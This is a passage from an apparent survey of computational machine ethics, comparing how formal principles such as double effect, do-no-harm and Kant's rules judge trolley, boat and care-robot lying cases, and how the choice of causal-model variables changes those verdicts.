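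The other, more worrying detail is that none of the five formulas refers to the agent's alternatives. Suppose the bystander could derail the trolley harmlessly but throws the switch and kills the man anyway. The act is still neutral, the aim is still good, the death is still not a means to anything, and the total is still 4, so the formula permits it. The utilitarian and Pareto formulas both forbid it because they compare options. Walzer's requirement that agents accept some burden to reduce the harm would help, but it would need a sixth condition.

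### The verdicts

Lindner and colleagues tabulate the verdicts of three principles on their three cases. The table here adds a bottom row for the do-no-harm formula, applied to the same models.

| Principle | Throw switch | Refrain | Throw person overboard | Refrain | Lie | Refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden |
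| Double effect | Permitted | Not applicable | Permitted | Not applicable | Forbidden | Not applicable |
| Pareto | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |
| Do no harm | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |

In the boat case, the Pareto principle forbids doing nothing. The biggest person dies either way, so throwing that person overboard saves three others and makes nothing worse.

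Lindner and colleagues explain double effect's verdict on the boat by noting that the throw is not a but-for cause of the death, but the formula does not depend on this. Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, the throw does cause the death, but the total is still −1 + 3 = 2, and the death cannot be a means because nothing else in these equations depends on it. Do-no-harm's verdict on the boat, however, does change with the definition of causation.

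The table marks refraining as "not applicable", on the ground that it has no direct consequences for the principle to assess, yet the accompanying text calls it permissible in both the trolley and the lying cases. The formulas give a third answer, that refraining is impermissible. Someone who refrains causes nothing, so the total is 0, and the proportion condition fails because it requires a total greater than 0. In Lindner and Möllney's trolley model, the agent who refrains intends only to refrain, so the good-aim condition fails too. A program that only evaluated the five formulas would therefore forbid the robot to lie and also forbid it not to lie. The sensible repair is to add an explicit exemption for refraining.

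### What the means condition adds

The robot's lie passes the intention condition only because the modeller listed its intentions as the lie and Mr Smith's health. Halpern's test gives a different list. Suppose the robot's preferences match HERA's values, so lying is worth 4 and refraining is worth −5. If Mr Smith were going to have the false belief anyway, refraining would also be worth −1 + 5 = 4, and the robot would have no reason to prefer lying. The robot therefore intends the false belief. Since the false belief has a negative value, the intention condition already forbids the lie.

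Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, in effect treat the means condition as redundant. They merge the two conditions into one because they hold that using an event as a means amounts to intending it, unless a model represents intentions separately.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord represent intending a harm separately from using it as a means. In their simulations, the agent believes it ought to save two people on the track, and the program infers from this that it intends to save them. The program does not infer that the agent intends the death of the man it pushes, so pushing fails only the condition about means. This condition also rules out pushing by agents that the utility calculation misses, such as a person who pushes in a rage. It also distinguishes double effect from the doctrine of triple effect, proposed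 by the philosopher Frances Kamm, which allows some harms that serve as means if the agent does not intend them. That distinction disappears if every means automatically counts as intended.

However, HERA's version of the condition is too strict. Suppose surgeons will transplant the dead man's kidney into a patient who would otherwise die, but the bystander knows nothing about the patient and throws the switch to save the five. The man's death is bad and causes a good effect, the patient's survival, so the formula forbids throwing the switch, even though it would be permissible if there were no patient. Mangan's wording avoids this because it concerns the good effect that the agent is aiming at. Adding I(y) to the formula, so that it covers only intended goods, would fix the problem. For a rational agent with known preferences, the repaired condition would add little to a derived intention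 condition. It would mainly be useful for agents whose preferences are unknown or who don't follow them.

### Giving reasons for a verdict

A verdict of "forbidden" is of little use to the person who asked unless it comes with a reason. HERA's robot, IMMANUEL, can report which condition failed. For example, it can tell someone that the principle of double effect does not allow the lie because the lie uses a bad means. Lindner and Möllney extract such reasons from the formula, so the modeller has no extra work to do.

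A sufficient reason for a moral verdict is a minimal set of facts that guarantees the verdict whatever else is true. A necessary reason is a minimal condition without which the verdict would have been the opposite. Logicians call these prime implicants and prime implicates, respectively, and have standard ways to compute them.

In one example, a trolley is heading for person 1, and person 2 is on the side track. The do-no-harm principle permits refraining from pulling the lever. One sufficient reason is that refraining does not cause person 1's death and that person 2's survival is not bad, which is correct but sounds rather strange. A necessary reason is that refraining does not cause person 1's death. The program searches for a necessary reason that is also part of a sufficient one, an idea adapted from the philosopher J. L. Mackie, and outputs "Refraining is permissible, because refraining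 does not cause the death of person 1." To explain why pulling the lever is forbidden, it negates the formula and repeats the procedure, which gives the reason that person 2's death is bad and pulling causes it.

This fails when a verdict has more than one sufficient reason. If pulling the lever kills two people, either death is enough to forbid it, so neither is necessary. The necessary reasons are all disjunctions, such as "it causes the first death or it causes the second". None of these is part of a sufficient reason, so the program has to use a clumsier explanation instead.

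Lindner and Möllney also mention a problem raised by the philosopher Michael Stocker. Someone who visits a friend in hospital "because doing so does not cause harm" gives the wrong sort of reason, even though the visit is permissible. The explanation about person 1 depends on HERA's assumption that refraining never causes harm, so it would not persuade anyone who rejects that assumption.

### Using people merely as means

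None of these formulas mentions people, so Kant's rule against treating anyone merely as a means needs the richer models of Bentzen and Lindner, which record whom each action or consequence affects. In these models, an action treats a person as an end if at least one of its goals affects them for the better and none affects them for the worse. The rule is then

for every person p: Means(p) → End(p)

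The hard part is defining Means, and Bentzen and Lindner offer two readings. On the narrow reading, an action treats someone as a means if it affects them through something that causes one of its goals. On the broad reading, it does so if any of its direct consequences affects them. The narrow reading permits throwing the switch because the man on the side track contributes nothing to the goal. The broad reading forbids it because his death affects him and he gains nothing from the goal.

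The Kantian rule forbids suicide to escape pain, since the dead person is no longer there to benefit, but permits amputating one's own leg to survive. Double effect, strictly applied, forbids the amputation as a bad means to a good end. But the Kantian rule is very demanding about people's goals. A taxi passenger must count the driver's earnings among the goals of the ride, and someone who fights off a murderer must aim partly to keep the murderer out of jail.

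The rule is lax in other cases. It permits Bob to walk past Alice while she is drowning, because he is not using her. Bentzen and Lindner add a second principle for such cases, which requires the agent to choose, among the permitted actions, one whose goals benefit the most people. They found no satisfactory way to express Kant's claim that a person with artistic talent ought to develop it, since laziness and art both benefit the same person.

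The formula permits the care robot to lie to Mr Smith. The false belief affects him and leads to the goal, so the robot treats him as a means, but the goal is his own health, so the robot also treats him as an end. This result is awkward because Kant famously held that nobody may lie, even to a murderer. The formula would also permit a surgeon to amputate a patient's leg without asking, because it has no term for consent. Bentzen and Lindner say they are not aiming for the correct interpretation of Kant, but consent is close to the centre of most people's idea of what is wrong with using someone.

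### Adding time and events

A structural equation links the lever to the death in one step and leaves out the trolley's journey. Berreby and colleagues represent the journey with the event calculus, a logic in which events make facts become true or stop being true. They write it in answer set programming, where the programmer states rules and a solver finds the sets of conclusions that fit them. Rules can hold by default, so new information can overturn a conclusion.

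In Berreby and colleagues' trolley model, the train starts on section 0 of the main track, five people are on section 4, and one person is on section 3 of the side track. Throwing the switch only moves the train to the side track. The train's running and crashing are automatic events that follow when their preconditions hold. The model also includes the bridge and the onlooker who can be pushed, and the solver finds that throwing the switch is the only permissible action. It does so without a rule that labels pushing an intentional killing. They criticize an earlier program by Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya for having that label written into its rules.

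They also define prevention separately from causation. One event prevents a second if it removes one of the second event's preconditions, all the other preconditions were in place, and the second event never happens. A good result can then come about by causing something good or preventing something bad, so the ban on bad means requires four rules.

Their proportion condition compares one bad event with one good event at a time, by the number of people in each, and never adds up the deaths. If an action causes three separate crashes that kill one person each and prevents one crash that would have killed two, every comparison is one death against two, so the rule permits killing three people to save two.

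Later work turned this approach into a general framework called ACE, for action, causality and ethics. *ACE modular framework for computational ethics* (2021) keeps the description of events separate from the ethical rules, so that a modeller can change one without changing the other. In *Action Languages Based Actual Causality in Ethical Decision Making Contexts*, Sarmiento, Cavalli and colleagues (2022) add simultaneous events and replace the but-for test with a version of NESS.

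In Sarmiento and colleagues' main example, a loudspeaker factory starts production, and its waste alone pushes pollution in a lake to the limit at which a village loses its drinking water. A few hours later a medicine factory starts up, and because its treatment plant is broken, its waste would have done the same. Under the but-for test that HERA uses, neither factory caused the loss, so both would satisfy a do-no-harm formula. Under NESS, the loudspeaker factory caused it, and if the two had started together, both would have caused it. Sarmiento and colleagues also warn against simply comparing the world before and after an action. If a hitman shoots one of the people on the track before the trolley arrives, that method attributes the death to the bystander.

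### Lying to a murderer

*Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026) extends answer set programming to what people say. Its example comes from Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, set in the Spanish Civil War. Fascist soldiers interrogate the anarchist Pablo about where his comrade Ramon is hiding. Pablo believes that Ramon is at his family's house. In the paper's version, he first says Madrid, which is false and protects Ramon. Pressed again, he says the cemetery. He thinks this is false too, but Ramon has moved there, and the soldiers find and kill him.

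Benjamin Constant and Kant disagreed about a case like this in the 1790s. Constant argued that people owe the truth only to those with a right to it, and that a murderer looking for a victim has no such right. Kant replied that the duty not to lie has no exceptions, and that a liar is responsible for the harm if the lie happens to lead the murderer to the victim.

The program runs the same causal rules twice, once from Pablo's beliefs and once from the facts. This lets it classify the cemetery answer as dishonest but true, and compare the consequences Pablo expected with the actual consequences. Its verdicts on the two lies are as follows.

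| Theory | "Madrid" | "The cemetery" |
|---|---|---|
| Kant: never lie and never enable a killing | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Constant: a murderer has no right to the truth | Permitted | Permitted |
| Variant of Constant: a lie is excusable if the truth would be worse | Permitted | Permitted |
| Best expected consequences | Permitted, followed by an escape | Forbidden |
| Best actual consequences | Permitted | Forbidden |

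Whether a lie's expected consequences make it permissible depends on which options the program considers. The cemetery lie is permissible when judged on its own, because Pablo expects it to protect Ramon. But Pablo expects that sending the soldiers to distant Madrid would also give him a chance to escape, so once the program includes this option, only the Madrid lie is permissible.

Icard and colleagues then change only the questioner, who becomes a friend of Pablo's who is not a murderer by nature but has a private motive to kill Ramon. Constant's rule now forbids the lie, while the variant still permits it. This result is useful because the two rules are easy to confuse in conversation. However, the program treats anything Pablo does not believe as something he believes to be false. It therefore cannot represent a person who names a place with no idea whether Ramon is there, which is a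 natural way to read a desperate man's answer.

### Reasoning about what agents know and intend

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord think that all such programs lack something essential that their logic, the deontic cognitive event calculus, provides. Its operators, such as "knows" and "intends", apply to whole statements and can be nested, as in "Alice knows that Bob intends to leave". Ordinary logic handles such statements badly. Suppose a detective knows that the owner of the knife is the killer, and Moe owns the knife. If "knows" is an ordinary predicate, it follows that the detective knows Moe is the killer, which may be false if the detective doesn't know who owns the knife.

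Their program tries to prove each condition of double effect from a list of statements about the world, rather than checking a formula in a model. To test whether a harm is a means, it deletes every statement that mentions the things involved in the harm and checks whether the good effect still follows. The two people on the main track still survive if the man on the side track is removed, but not if the man on the bridge is removed. This test resembles Foot's question about the victim who escapes, but it is cruder. In their own example, where a bat breaks a window, the test deletes the window along with the bat. They call the definition a first cut.

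They also argue that a program cannot derive intentions from utilities. Most people would put a high value on winning a million dollars, but few intend to win it. This is a fair objection to inferring intentions directly from desires, but not to the counterfactual definitions, which depend on why an agent acted as it did. In another of their examples, two self-driving cars have the same utilities and both hit a dog to avoid a person, but one has learned to like killing dogs. The cars can have the same utilities and different intentions if the utilities are moral values, but not if they are each car's own preferences, because only one car likes killing dogs.

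### A logic for universal laws

Kant's other well-known test is to act only on a maxim that one could will as a universal law. A maxim has the form "I will do this action for this purpose". *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) turns the test into a search for a contradiction. The program takes an agent's maxim and constructs the corresponding law, under which everyone with that purpose does that action. It then assumes that the agent wills both the law and the maxim. If a contradiction follows, the maxim is impermissible.

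In the main example, Karli wants money to travel, so she wants to promise Jan that she will repay him, though she does not intend to. If everyone who wanted travel money made false promises, nobody would believe them, and Karli's promise would not get her the money. She would therefore be willing a world in which a false promise both gets her the money and fails to. Olson proves similar results for murdering a rival job candidate and for never helping anyone. The approach is attractive because nobody has to enter "lying is wrong" or assign lying a value of −1.

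The program does need background facts, but these can make Kant's test redundant. Olson assumes that a promise brings in money only if the other person believes it, and that people believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones. As written, a single false promise anywhere destroys belief. But Karli's maxim already includes both a false promise and the claim that it will bring in money. Under Olson's assumptions, these contradict each other before the maxim is universalized, so the proof reaches the right verdict without any contribution from Kant's test. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional abuse and that the logic needs quantifiers such as "most" to express this.

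The result also depends on how the agent describes the action. Olson notes that the logic might permit the murder if Karli's maxim were to destroy "a collection of cells". Choosing the right description takes moral judgement, which the method was supposed to replace.

### Passing by doing nothing

Many ethical rules have the form "if A, then B". A formula of this form is true whenever A is false, and logicians then call it vacuously true.

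Adedeji, Farayola and colleagues (2026), in *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health*, ran into the problem with a system that would look for signs of mental illness in people's spending. They wrote rules about consent, privacy and fairness, such as a ban on collecting data without valid consent, and checked them with a solver called Z3. It found the rules consistent, meaning that some possible system satisfies them all. The system it found broke no rules because it did nothing. It neither collected nor used data, recorded no withdrawals of consent and had no supervisor.

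Adedeji and colleagues responded with two further kinds of test. First, they described a violation of each rule, such as using data after a participant withdraws, and the solver confirmed that it was impossible. This provides limited reassurance because the solver's assumptions already included the rule forbidding the violation. In the second, more informative test, they checked whether the rules allow data collection when every requirement is met, and found that they do.

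HERA's do-no-harm formula has the same weakness. Refraining never causes anything in HERA's models, so it satisfies the formula in every model, whether it leaves one person to die or a million. Bentzen and Lindner's Kantian rule also permits refraining in the trolley case because refraining uses nobody. But the good-aim condition in double effect requires an intended good, which an agent who does nothing cannot satisfy by default, so the five formulas, read literally, forbid refraining. A programmer has to decide in each case whether inaction should pass automatically, and a positive test like the one for data collection is an easy way to find out what a formula does.

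### When principles disagree

HERA's verdicts conflict most clearly over the care robot's lie. The utilitarian principle permits only lying, and double effect forbids it. If the robot must satisfy both principles, it has no permissible option. If satisfying either one is enough, it may do anything that at least one of them permits. Conflict can also arise within a single theory. If Pablo cannot stay silent, the two duties that Icard and colleagues attribute to Kant forbid every answer he could give, since he expects the honest one to get Ramon killed.

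Lindner and colleagues regard having several principles as an advantage. An action that satisfies more of them may be acceptable to more people, different robots could have different moral outlooks, and a robot could hesitate and ask a human when its principles give conflicting verdicts. Icard and colleagues likewise say their framework does not settle the dispute between Kant and Constant, though it shows which facts would change each side's verdict. Leaving the choice of principle open is only a small drawback when these programs are used as tools for thinking about a case.

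A robot that has to act can reasonably ask for help in Mr Smith's living room, where a short delay will do no serious harm. On the boat or at the switch, however, waiting for an answer means refraining, which the utilitarian formula forbids in all three cases.

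## How the choice of variables changes the verdict

A formula about means and intentions can refer only to facts that the modeller has represented as variables. Two modellers can therefore agree about everything that happens in a case and still get opposite verdicts. The simplest example is the loop version of the trolley problem, where the trolley reaches the five people by either route unless it hits the man on the side track.

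### The loop, modelled twice

Halpern gives the loop separate variables for the hit and the death. Let A be 1 if the bystander pulls the lever, H be 1 if the trolley hits the man, D be 1 if he dies, and F be 1 if the five die. The equations are:

H = A

D = H

F = 1 − H

A second modeller uses a single variable, D, for both the hit and the death, so that D = A and F = 1 − D. The utilities are the same as before (−5 for the deaths of the five, −1 for the death of the one and −0.1 for pulling), so pulling is worth −1.1 in both models. The bystander intends an outcome if holding it fixed would make refraining worth at least −1.1.

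| Outcome held fixed | Value of refraining, hit and death separate | Value of refraining, one variable for both |
|---|---|---|
| None | −5 | −5 |
| The five survive | 0 | 0 |
| The trolley hits the man | −1 | No such variable |
| The man dies | −6 | −1 |

If the model has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man and for his death, the bystander intends the hit but not the death, since a man who died of something else would not stop the trolley. If one variable covers both, fixing his death also stops the trolley, so the bystander intends his death. Halpern thinks the single variable is appropriate if the agent cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. Oddly, a bystander who has heard of someone surviving such an accident would then intend less than one who hasn't.

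The footbridge case gives the same numbers because its equations are the same, with A standing for the push. The earlier result that the pusher intends the man's death came from a model with no variable for the collision. When the collision has its own variable, the pusher intends only the collision.

A natural response is that being hit by a trolley is itself a harm, apart from the killing. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, whose influence diagram also separates the hit from the killing, suggest that an intention to harm explains why people judge the loop less permissible than the ordinary case. Their explanation works only if the hit itself counts as a harm. A HERA modeller could give the hit a negative value, and the principle of double effect would then forbid pulling the lever. But another modeller could split the hit again into the trolley's collision with a heavy obstacle, which is neutral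 and stops the trolley, and the man's injury, which is bad but plays no part in stopping it.

### Splitting "dead on track"

The same thing happens in a published model of the footbridge case. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) adapts HERA's principles to automated planning, where a program searches for actions that turn a starting state into a goal state. The paper's variable for the big man has only two values, "on bridge" and "dead on track". Pushing him changes the first to the second, and the trolley kills the five if he is still on the bridge when it arrives.

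The push is assigned a value of −1, so it fails the condition that the act must not be bad in itself. It also fails the means condition. If we delete the effect "dead on track" from the push, the man stays on the bridge and the five die, so his being dead on the track is a means to their survival.

That deletion undoes both his fall and his death. Suppose the modeller instead uses two variables, one for his place (bridge or track) and one for his life (alive or dead). The push puts him on the track, the trolley kills him there, and whether the five survive depends only on his place. His death is worth −1 and his place 0. The push is also worth 0, the value Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel give to pulling the lever.

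| Condition of double effect | "Dead on track", push worth −1 | Place and life separate, push worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The act is good or neutral | Fails | Holds |
| The goal includes something good | Holds (the five live, +5) | Holds (+5) |
| The goal includes nothing bad | Holds | Holds |
| Nothing bad is a means to the goal | Fails | Holds |
| The final state is good on balance | Holds (−1 + 5 = 4) | Holds (−1 + 5 = 4) |

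The means condition now holds because deleting the man's death leaves him on the track, where he still stops the trolley. A modeller could rule the push impermissible by setting its value back to −1, but the verdict would then not depend on the causal analysis.

### The problem of closeness

Philosophers call this difficulty the problem of closeness. In Foot's example, a party of explorers lets a fat man lead them out of a cave. He gets stuck in the cave's mouth, the water behind them is rising, and they have a stick of dynamite. They might argue that they want only to blow him to pieces, and that his death is a side effect. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993) recount in *Quinn on Double Effect* that Foot thought a version of the principle that accepted this argument would be ridiculous, but that the principle's defenders would have considerable difficulty saying where to draw the line.

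Jonathan Bennett raised the problem in 1981 with a terror bomber, who bombs civilians to demoralize the enemy. A strategic bomber instead bombs a factory and foresees that people living nearby will die. Bennett pointed out that the terror bomber needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war ends, so the plan would work just as well if they then came back to life. Delaney's *Two Cheers for "Closeness"* describes the general pattern, in which what looks like an intended bad effect turns out to be an intended neutral effect closely connected to a foreseen bad one. *The Closeness Problem* (Stuchlik, 2021) explains that intentions can be so fine-grained that an agent almost never needs to intend harm. The problem also has practical stakes, since double effect is meant to ground the distinction between the two kinds of bombing in humanitarian law, as *Byproducts, Side-Effects, and the Law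 of War* (2023) notes.

*Plans and their Accomplishment* gives a simple answer to Bennett's bomber but warns that it does not work for more sophisticated cases. The bomber chooses to make the civilians seem dead by killing them. In the causal model, the bombs therefore cause the deaths, the deaths cause the appearance of death, and that appearance causes the enemy's loss of morale. If the deaths were guaranteed, the bomber would have no reason to drop the bombs, so the bomber intends the deaths.

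But the bomber can instead propose a fork, in which the blast puts people's bodies into a condition that both makes them look dead and kills them. In this model, the deaths do not contribute to the appearance of death. FitzPatrick (2006), in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, regards this reply as sophistry but accepts that the simple answer does not refute it.

The chain also has an awkward consequence for self-defence. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994) describes someone who can stop a potentially lethal attacker only by firing a flame-thrower at close range. Followers of Aquinas would say that the defender may intend only to incapacitate the attacker. But if the bomber kills people in order to make them look dead, the defender seems to kill the attacker in order to incapacitate him.

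FitzPatrick objects more generally to counterfactual tests. The bomber would be just as happy if by some miracle the bombs only knocked people out, but FitzPatrick argues that this shows only that their deaths were not the bomber's end, and that they could still be the chosen means. This seriously challenges the methods described so far, because an intervention such as do(D = 0) is such a miracle.

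### Merging variables that cannot come apart

FitzPatrick proposes asking how the intended state of affairs is related to the harm. An agent can intend that state without intending the harm if it merely causes the harm, but not if the agent knows that it constitutes the harm. Turning the trolley causes a man's death further down the line, whereas the man in the cave's being blown to pieces constitutes his being killed. The explorers therefore cannot intend to blow him to pieces without intending to kill him, just as an archer cannot aim at a spot on a target without aiming at the target.

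The corresponding modelling rule is to use a single variable for two states when one constitutes the other. A good technical reason for this rule is that separate variables allow a program to change one state while holding the other fixed, which makes no sense if they are the same event.

It is harder to say when to merge, and FitzPatrick rejects several simpler criteria:

- **Identity of acts.** The bystander's turning the trolley is also the bystander's killing the man, since a single movement of the hand does both. Merging on this ground would condemn the ordinary diversion.
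- **Causal necessity.** This would condemn it too, since the man's death may be certain once the trolley turns.
- **Logical entailment.** This would merge too little. Even crushing someone's skull does not logically entail that they are injured.

FitzPatrick decides cases partly by whether the harm is a separate event. If a defender cuts an attacker on Monday and the attacker dies on Tuesday, the cutting and the dying are different events, so the defender can intend only the cut. In the loop case, we would then merge the hit with the death if the man dies at once, but keep them separate if he dies in hospital the next day. The bystander would intend the man's death in the first case but not the second. It is hard to believe that a slower death makes the diversion easier to justify.

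The objects involved also matter. FitzPatrick holds that obliterating an area constitutes destroying the people in it, whereas removing a cancerous uterus only causes the death of the fetus inside. These judgements are defensible, but a programmer would struggle to state the rule behind them. FitzPatrick does not offer necessary and sufficient conditions, and compares the unclear cases to dusk, which does not stop us from distinguishing day from night. That is a fair philosophical reply, but a modeller still has to decide whether to represent the act and the harm with one variable or two.

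Merging also does not fix the split footbridge model, because being on the track does not constitute being dead. The man is alive there until the trolley arrives. To make the rule work, the modeller has to add a variable for the collision and merge it with the death. If the modeller leaves the collision out, by accident or on purpose, the rule still permits pushing.

Finally, the rule needs an exception for conventions. Suppose a university makes any student with an F ineligible for financial aid. The F then constitutes ineligibility, but a teacher who dislikes the policy can surely give the F without intending the student to lose the money. FitzPatrick therefore limits the rule to natural relations, so the modeller must also record which relations depend on other people's conventions.

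### Marking the use of a person

Warren Quinn tried to avoid the question of closeness. In 1989, he proposed the concept of direct agency, in which an agent deliberately involves someone in something to further a purpose through that involvement, and the involvement harms them. The agent need not intend the harm itself. Quinn held that direct agency is not always wrong, but that it requires more benefit to justify it.

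To apply this in a causal model, we can mark every variable that involves a person. The program then flags an action if the agent intends a marked outcome and foresees that it will harm that person. In the loop, the bystander intends the trolley to hit the man, and in the split footbridge model, the agent intends the man to be on the track. Both outcomes involve the victim and lead to his death, so the program flags both actions. In the ordinary case, the bystander intends the trolley to take the side track. That outcome involves nobody, so the program doesn't flag the action.

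This rule is less sensitive to splitting than the others. Suppose a modeller adds a neutral variable for whether something is blocking the track. The man's presence on the track still counts as intended, because the track is blocked only if he is on it. The modeller could hide this by writing an equation in which the push blocks the track directly, but that equation would be false, since removing the man would clear the track.

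But under the rule, some acts that most people see nothing wrong with count as direct agency. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to shield others uses his own body as a means, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Quinn restricts direct agency to violations of the victim's rights, which would exclude volunteers. That is reasonable, but the program then needs, as input, a specification of who has which rights, and working that out is a large part of what a moral check is supposed to help with.

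In another of Bennett's counterexamples, patients with a dangerous infection are quarantined until protective masks arrive for the doctors, by which time it will be too late to cure them. FitzPatrick replies that the disease kills them, not the quarantine. However, a program using the but-for test would count the quarantine as a cause of death if the doctors would otherwise have treated the patients in time. To get FitzPatrick's answer, the modeller would have to distinguish killing from letting die in the equations.

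Fischer and colleagues argue that the problem of closeness still arises. In their example, Jack wants to ask Mary out without Sam listening, so he gets Sam to leave the library by lying about some music at a coffeehouse. A drunk driver kills Sam on the way. Jack has deliberately involved Sam in something, slightly against Sam's interests, and Sam has died as a result. To exclude this case, one could require the harm to come from precisely the aspect of the involvement that serves the agent's purpose, since Jack needed Sam only to leave the library. But the terror bomber needed the civilians only to seem dead, so this requirement would exclude the bomber too. A simpler way to exclude Jack is to require that the agent foresee the harm, which is how FitzPatrick reads Quinn.

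FitzPatrick's own counterexample is harder to answer. A bomber plans to destroy an empty city because the enemy government, watching from afar, will believe that its people have died. At the last minute, the bomber learns that the population has returned, but bombs the city anyway. The civilians' presence does not help the plan, so this is not direct agency, although FitzPatrick thinks it belongs with ordinary terror bombing. A critic could reply that the bomber's indifference to the deaths is a failure of proportion, since only an enormous benefit could justify killing a whole city, even as a side effect.

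### Treating near-certain harms as intended

A programmer might instead use oblique intent, which counts nearly certain side effects as intended. The man's death then counts as intended in both the loop and footbridge cases, whichever variables the modeller chooses. But, as before, this also forbids diverting the trolley in the ordinary case.

Counting only harms that are nearly certain given some intended outcome would still include the man's death in the ordinary case. The bystander intends the trolley to take the side track, and the man is certain to die if it does. We could exclude this case by considering only intended outcomes that involve the victim, but that would be Quinn's rule with a probability threshold.

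A surgeon who must harm a patient to save them would also be at fault under oblique intent, although Ashton cites double effect as the doctrine that excuses such surgeons.

The table shows each rule applied as a strict ban to the models with separate variables. In these models, the hit, the push and the man's place have no negative value.

| Rule | Ordinary trolley | Loop | Footbridge, place and life separate |
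|---|---|---|---|
| Double effect, unchanged | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Merge states when one constitutes the other | Permitted | Forbidden if the man dies at once | Permitted |
| Mark uses of persons | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Count near-certain harms as intended | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Marking uses of persons is the only rule here that reliably separates the ordinary case from the other two. But philosophers have not settled the underlying problem, and *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* argues that its strongest version is an unsolved dilemma.

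### When is a model fine enough?

There seems to be no published test for whether a model is detailed enough for a moral check. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) explain part of the reason in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*. Once someone has chosen the variables, the world determines which equations are correct, but the choice of variables is partly subjective. After a car crash, a traffic engineer may blame the design of the road, while a sociologist blames the pub near the highway. Each can build a model that supports their answer by choosing suitable variables.

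The objective part is already a problem for the one-variable model of the loop. Its equation F = 1 − D implies that the five would survive if the man died of a heart attack while the trolley stayed on the main line. That is false unless "dies" means "dies under the trolley". The two-variable model is therefore more accurate as well as more detailed, but it is the one under which the footbridge pusher can deny intending a death.

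A causal model is too coarse if it also fits a second story that produces a different intuition. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (Halpern 2014) finds such a story for each of five supposed counterexamples to the Halpern-Pearl definition of causation. Adding variables, or in one case changing which variables are exogenous, separates the two stories. The equations D = A and F = 1 − D fail this test. They describe the footbridge case, but also the ordinary trolley case if D stands for both the trolley's taking the side track and the man's death. Passing the test proves little, because there may be a second story that nobody has thought of yet.

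Another approach is to keep adding variables and see whether the verdict stops changing. Halpern and Hitchcock regard a stable verdict as strong reason to accept a model. However, Halpern's 2014 paper proves that the answer to "is this a cause?" can switch between yes and no infinitely often, even if every addition preserves the relations among the original variables. Under suitable assumptions about which situations are normal, the answer can change from yes to no but never back. Under a rule against causing harm, adding variables could then change a verdict only from "forbidden" to "permitted".

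That result concerns causation and does not cover the change from one variable to two in the loop. That change does not preserve the original relations, since the two models give different outcomes if the man dies without being hit.

A programmer could require a verdict to hold under every reasonable refinement of the causal model. The ban on pushing the man in front of the trolley would then fail, because his death is no longer a means once the model has separate variables for where he is and whether he lives. If the useful part of an event can nearly always be separated from the harmful part, the means condition will forbid almost nothing. A more cautious rule would forbid an action if any reasonable model forbids it. But this rule would forbid pulling the lever in the ordinary trolley case, because the coarse model of that case makes the man's death a means. Both rules require someone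 to decide which models are reasonable.

*Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) constrains the choice of variables by calling a model realistic only if its endogenous variables are directly or indirectly observable and its background variables correspond to properties that we understand and know to exist. This excludes invented variables, but it does not determine whether to separate the hit, the death and the man's place, because all three are observable.

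*When Everyone Can Build a Model* (2026) points out that a model can fit the data well and still have the wrong structure. If every man the trolley hits dies and no others do, records of past cases will fit both models of the loop equally well.

Choosing the variables also creates an opportunity for manipulation. *Causal Persuasion* (2026) analyses a sender who decides which variables to reveal and proposes a model connecting them. By leaving out relevant variables, the sender can get an audience to accept a false causal link, even though the proposed model fits all the data the audience can see. A company that writes the causal model for its own robot's moral check would be in a similar position. An auditor would need to check which variables the company left out, as well as whether the program evaluated the formula correctly.

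A program could help an auditor by running the same check on several models and reporting where the verdict changes. For the footbridge case, with the push valued at 0, it would report that double effect forbids pushing if the model treats "dead on track" as a single value, and permits it if place and life are separate variables. A person would still have to decide which model to use.

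## Judging plans of several steps, and the cost of checking

An action that looks wrong by itself can be part of a plan that harms nobody. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues designed the side-side track, a trolley case with two switches, to make this point. The first switch sends the trolley away from one person and towards five, and the second sends it on to an empty track. A program that judged only the first step would forbid it, because it endangers five people to save one.

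Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues expect people to accept the first throw only if the agent intends the second, but left testing this for later work. In their model, the agent intends to save all six people. Each throw carries a small penalty, so the agent would have no reason to throw the first switch without the person on the main track, or the second without the five. Even a check that only counts lives must include the rest of the plan, because the first throw alone leads to four more deaths than doing nothing.

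### Principles for whole plans

Lindner and colleagues extended HERA's principles to plans, using a standard format from automated planning. A state gives a value to every variable, such as the position of the trolley. An action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which change the state. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal.

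The format also includes outside events, which happen automatically at fixed times. In the ordinary trolley case, the trolley moves onto one of the tracks at time 1 and kills whoever is there at time 2, so the agent can save the five only by pulling the lever at time 0. The modeller assigns values to actions and facts, and the value of a plan is the total for the facts in its final state. The principles then become:

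- **Deontological:** no action in the plan has a negative value.
- **Utilitarian:** the agent could not have reached a state with a higher value.
- **Do no harm:** skipping some of the plan's actions, in any combination, would not remove any bad fact from the final state.
- **Asimovian:** no alternative plan whatsoever would remove any bad fact from the final state. The name refers to Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which also forbids a robot to let harm happen through inaction.
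- **Do no instrumental harm:** no bad fact in the final state is a means to the goal.

Double effect keeps its five conditions, with the deontological principle as the one about the act and do-no-instrumental-harm as the one about means.

In the side-side track case, suppose the one person's survival is worth +1 and their death −1, the five people's survival is worth +5 and their deaths −5, and the switches are neutral. The goal is to save the one person.

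| | Do nothing | First switch only | Both switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the final state | 4 | −4 | 6 |
| Deontological | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Utilitarian | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Do no harm | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |
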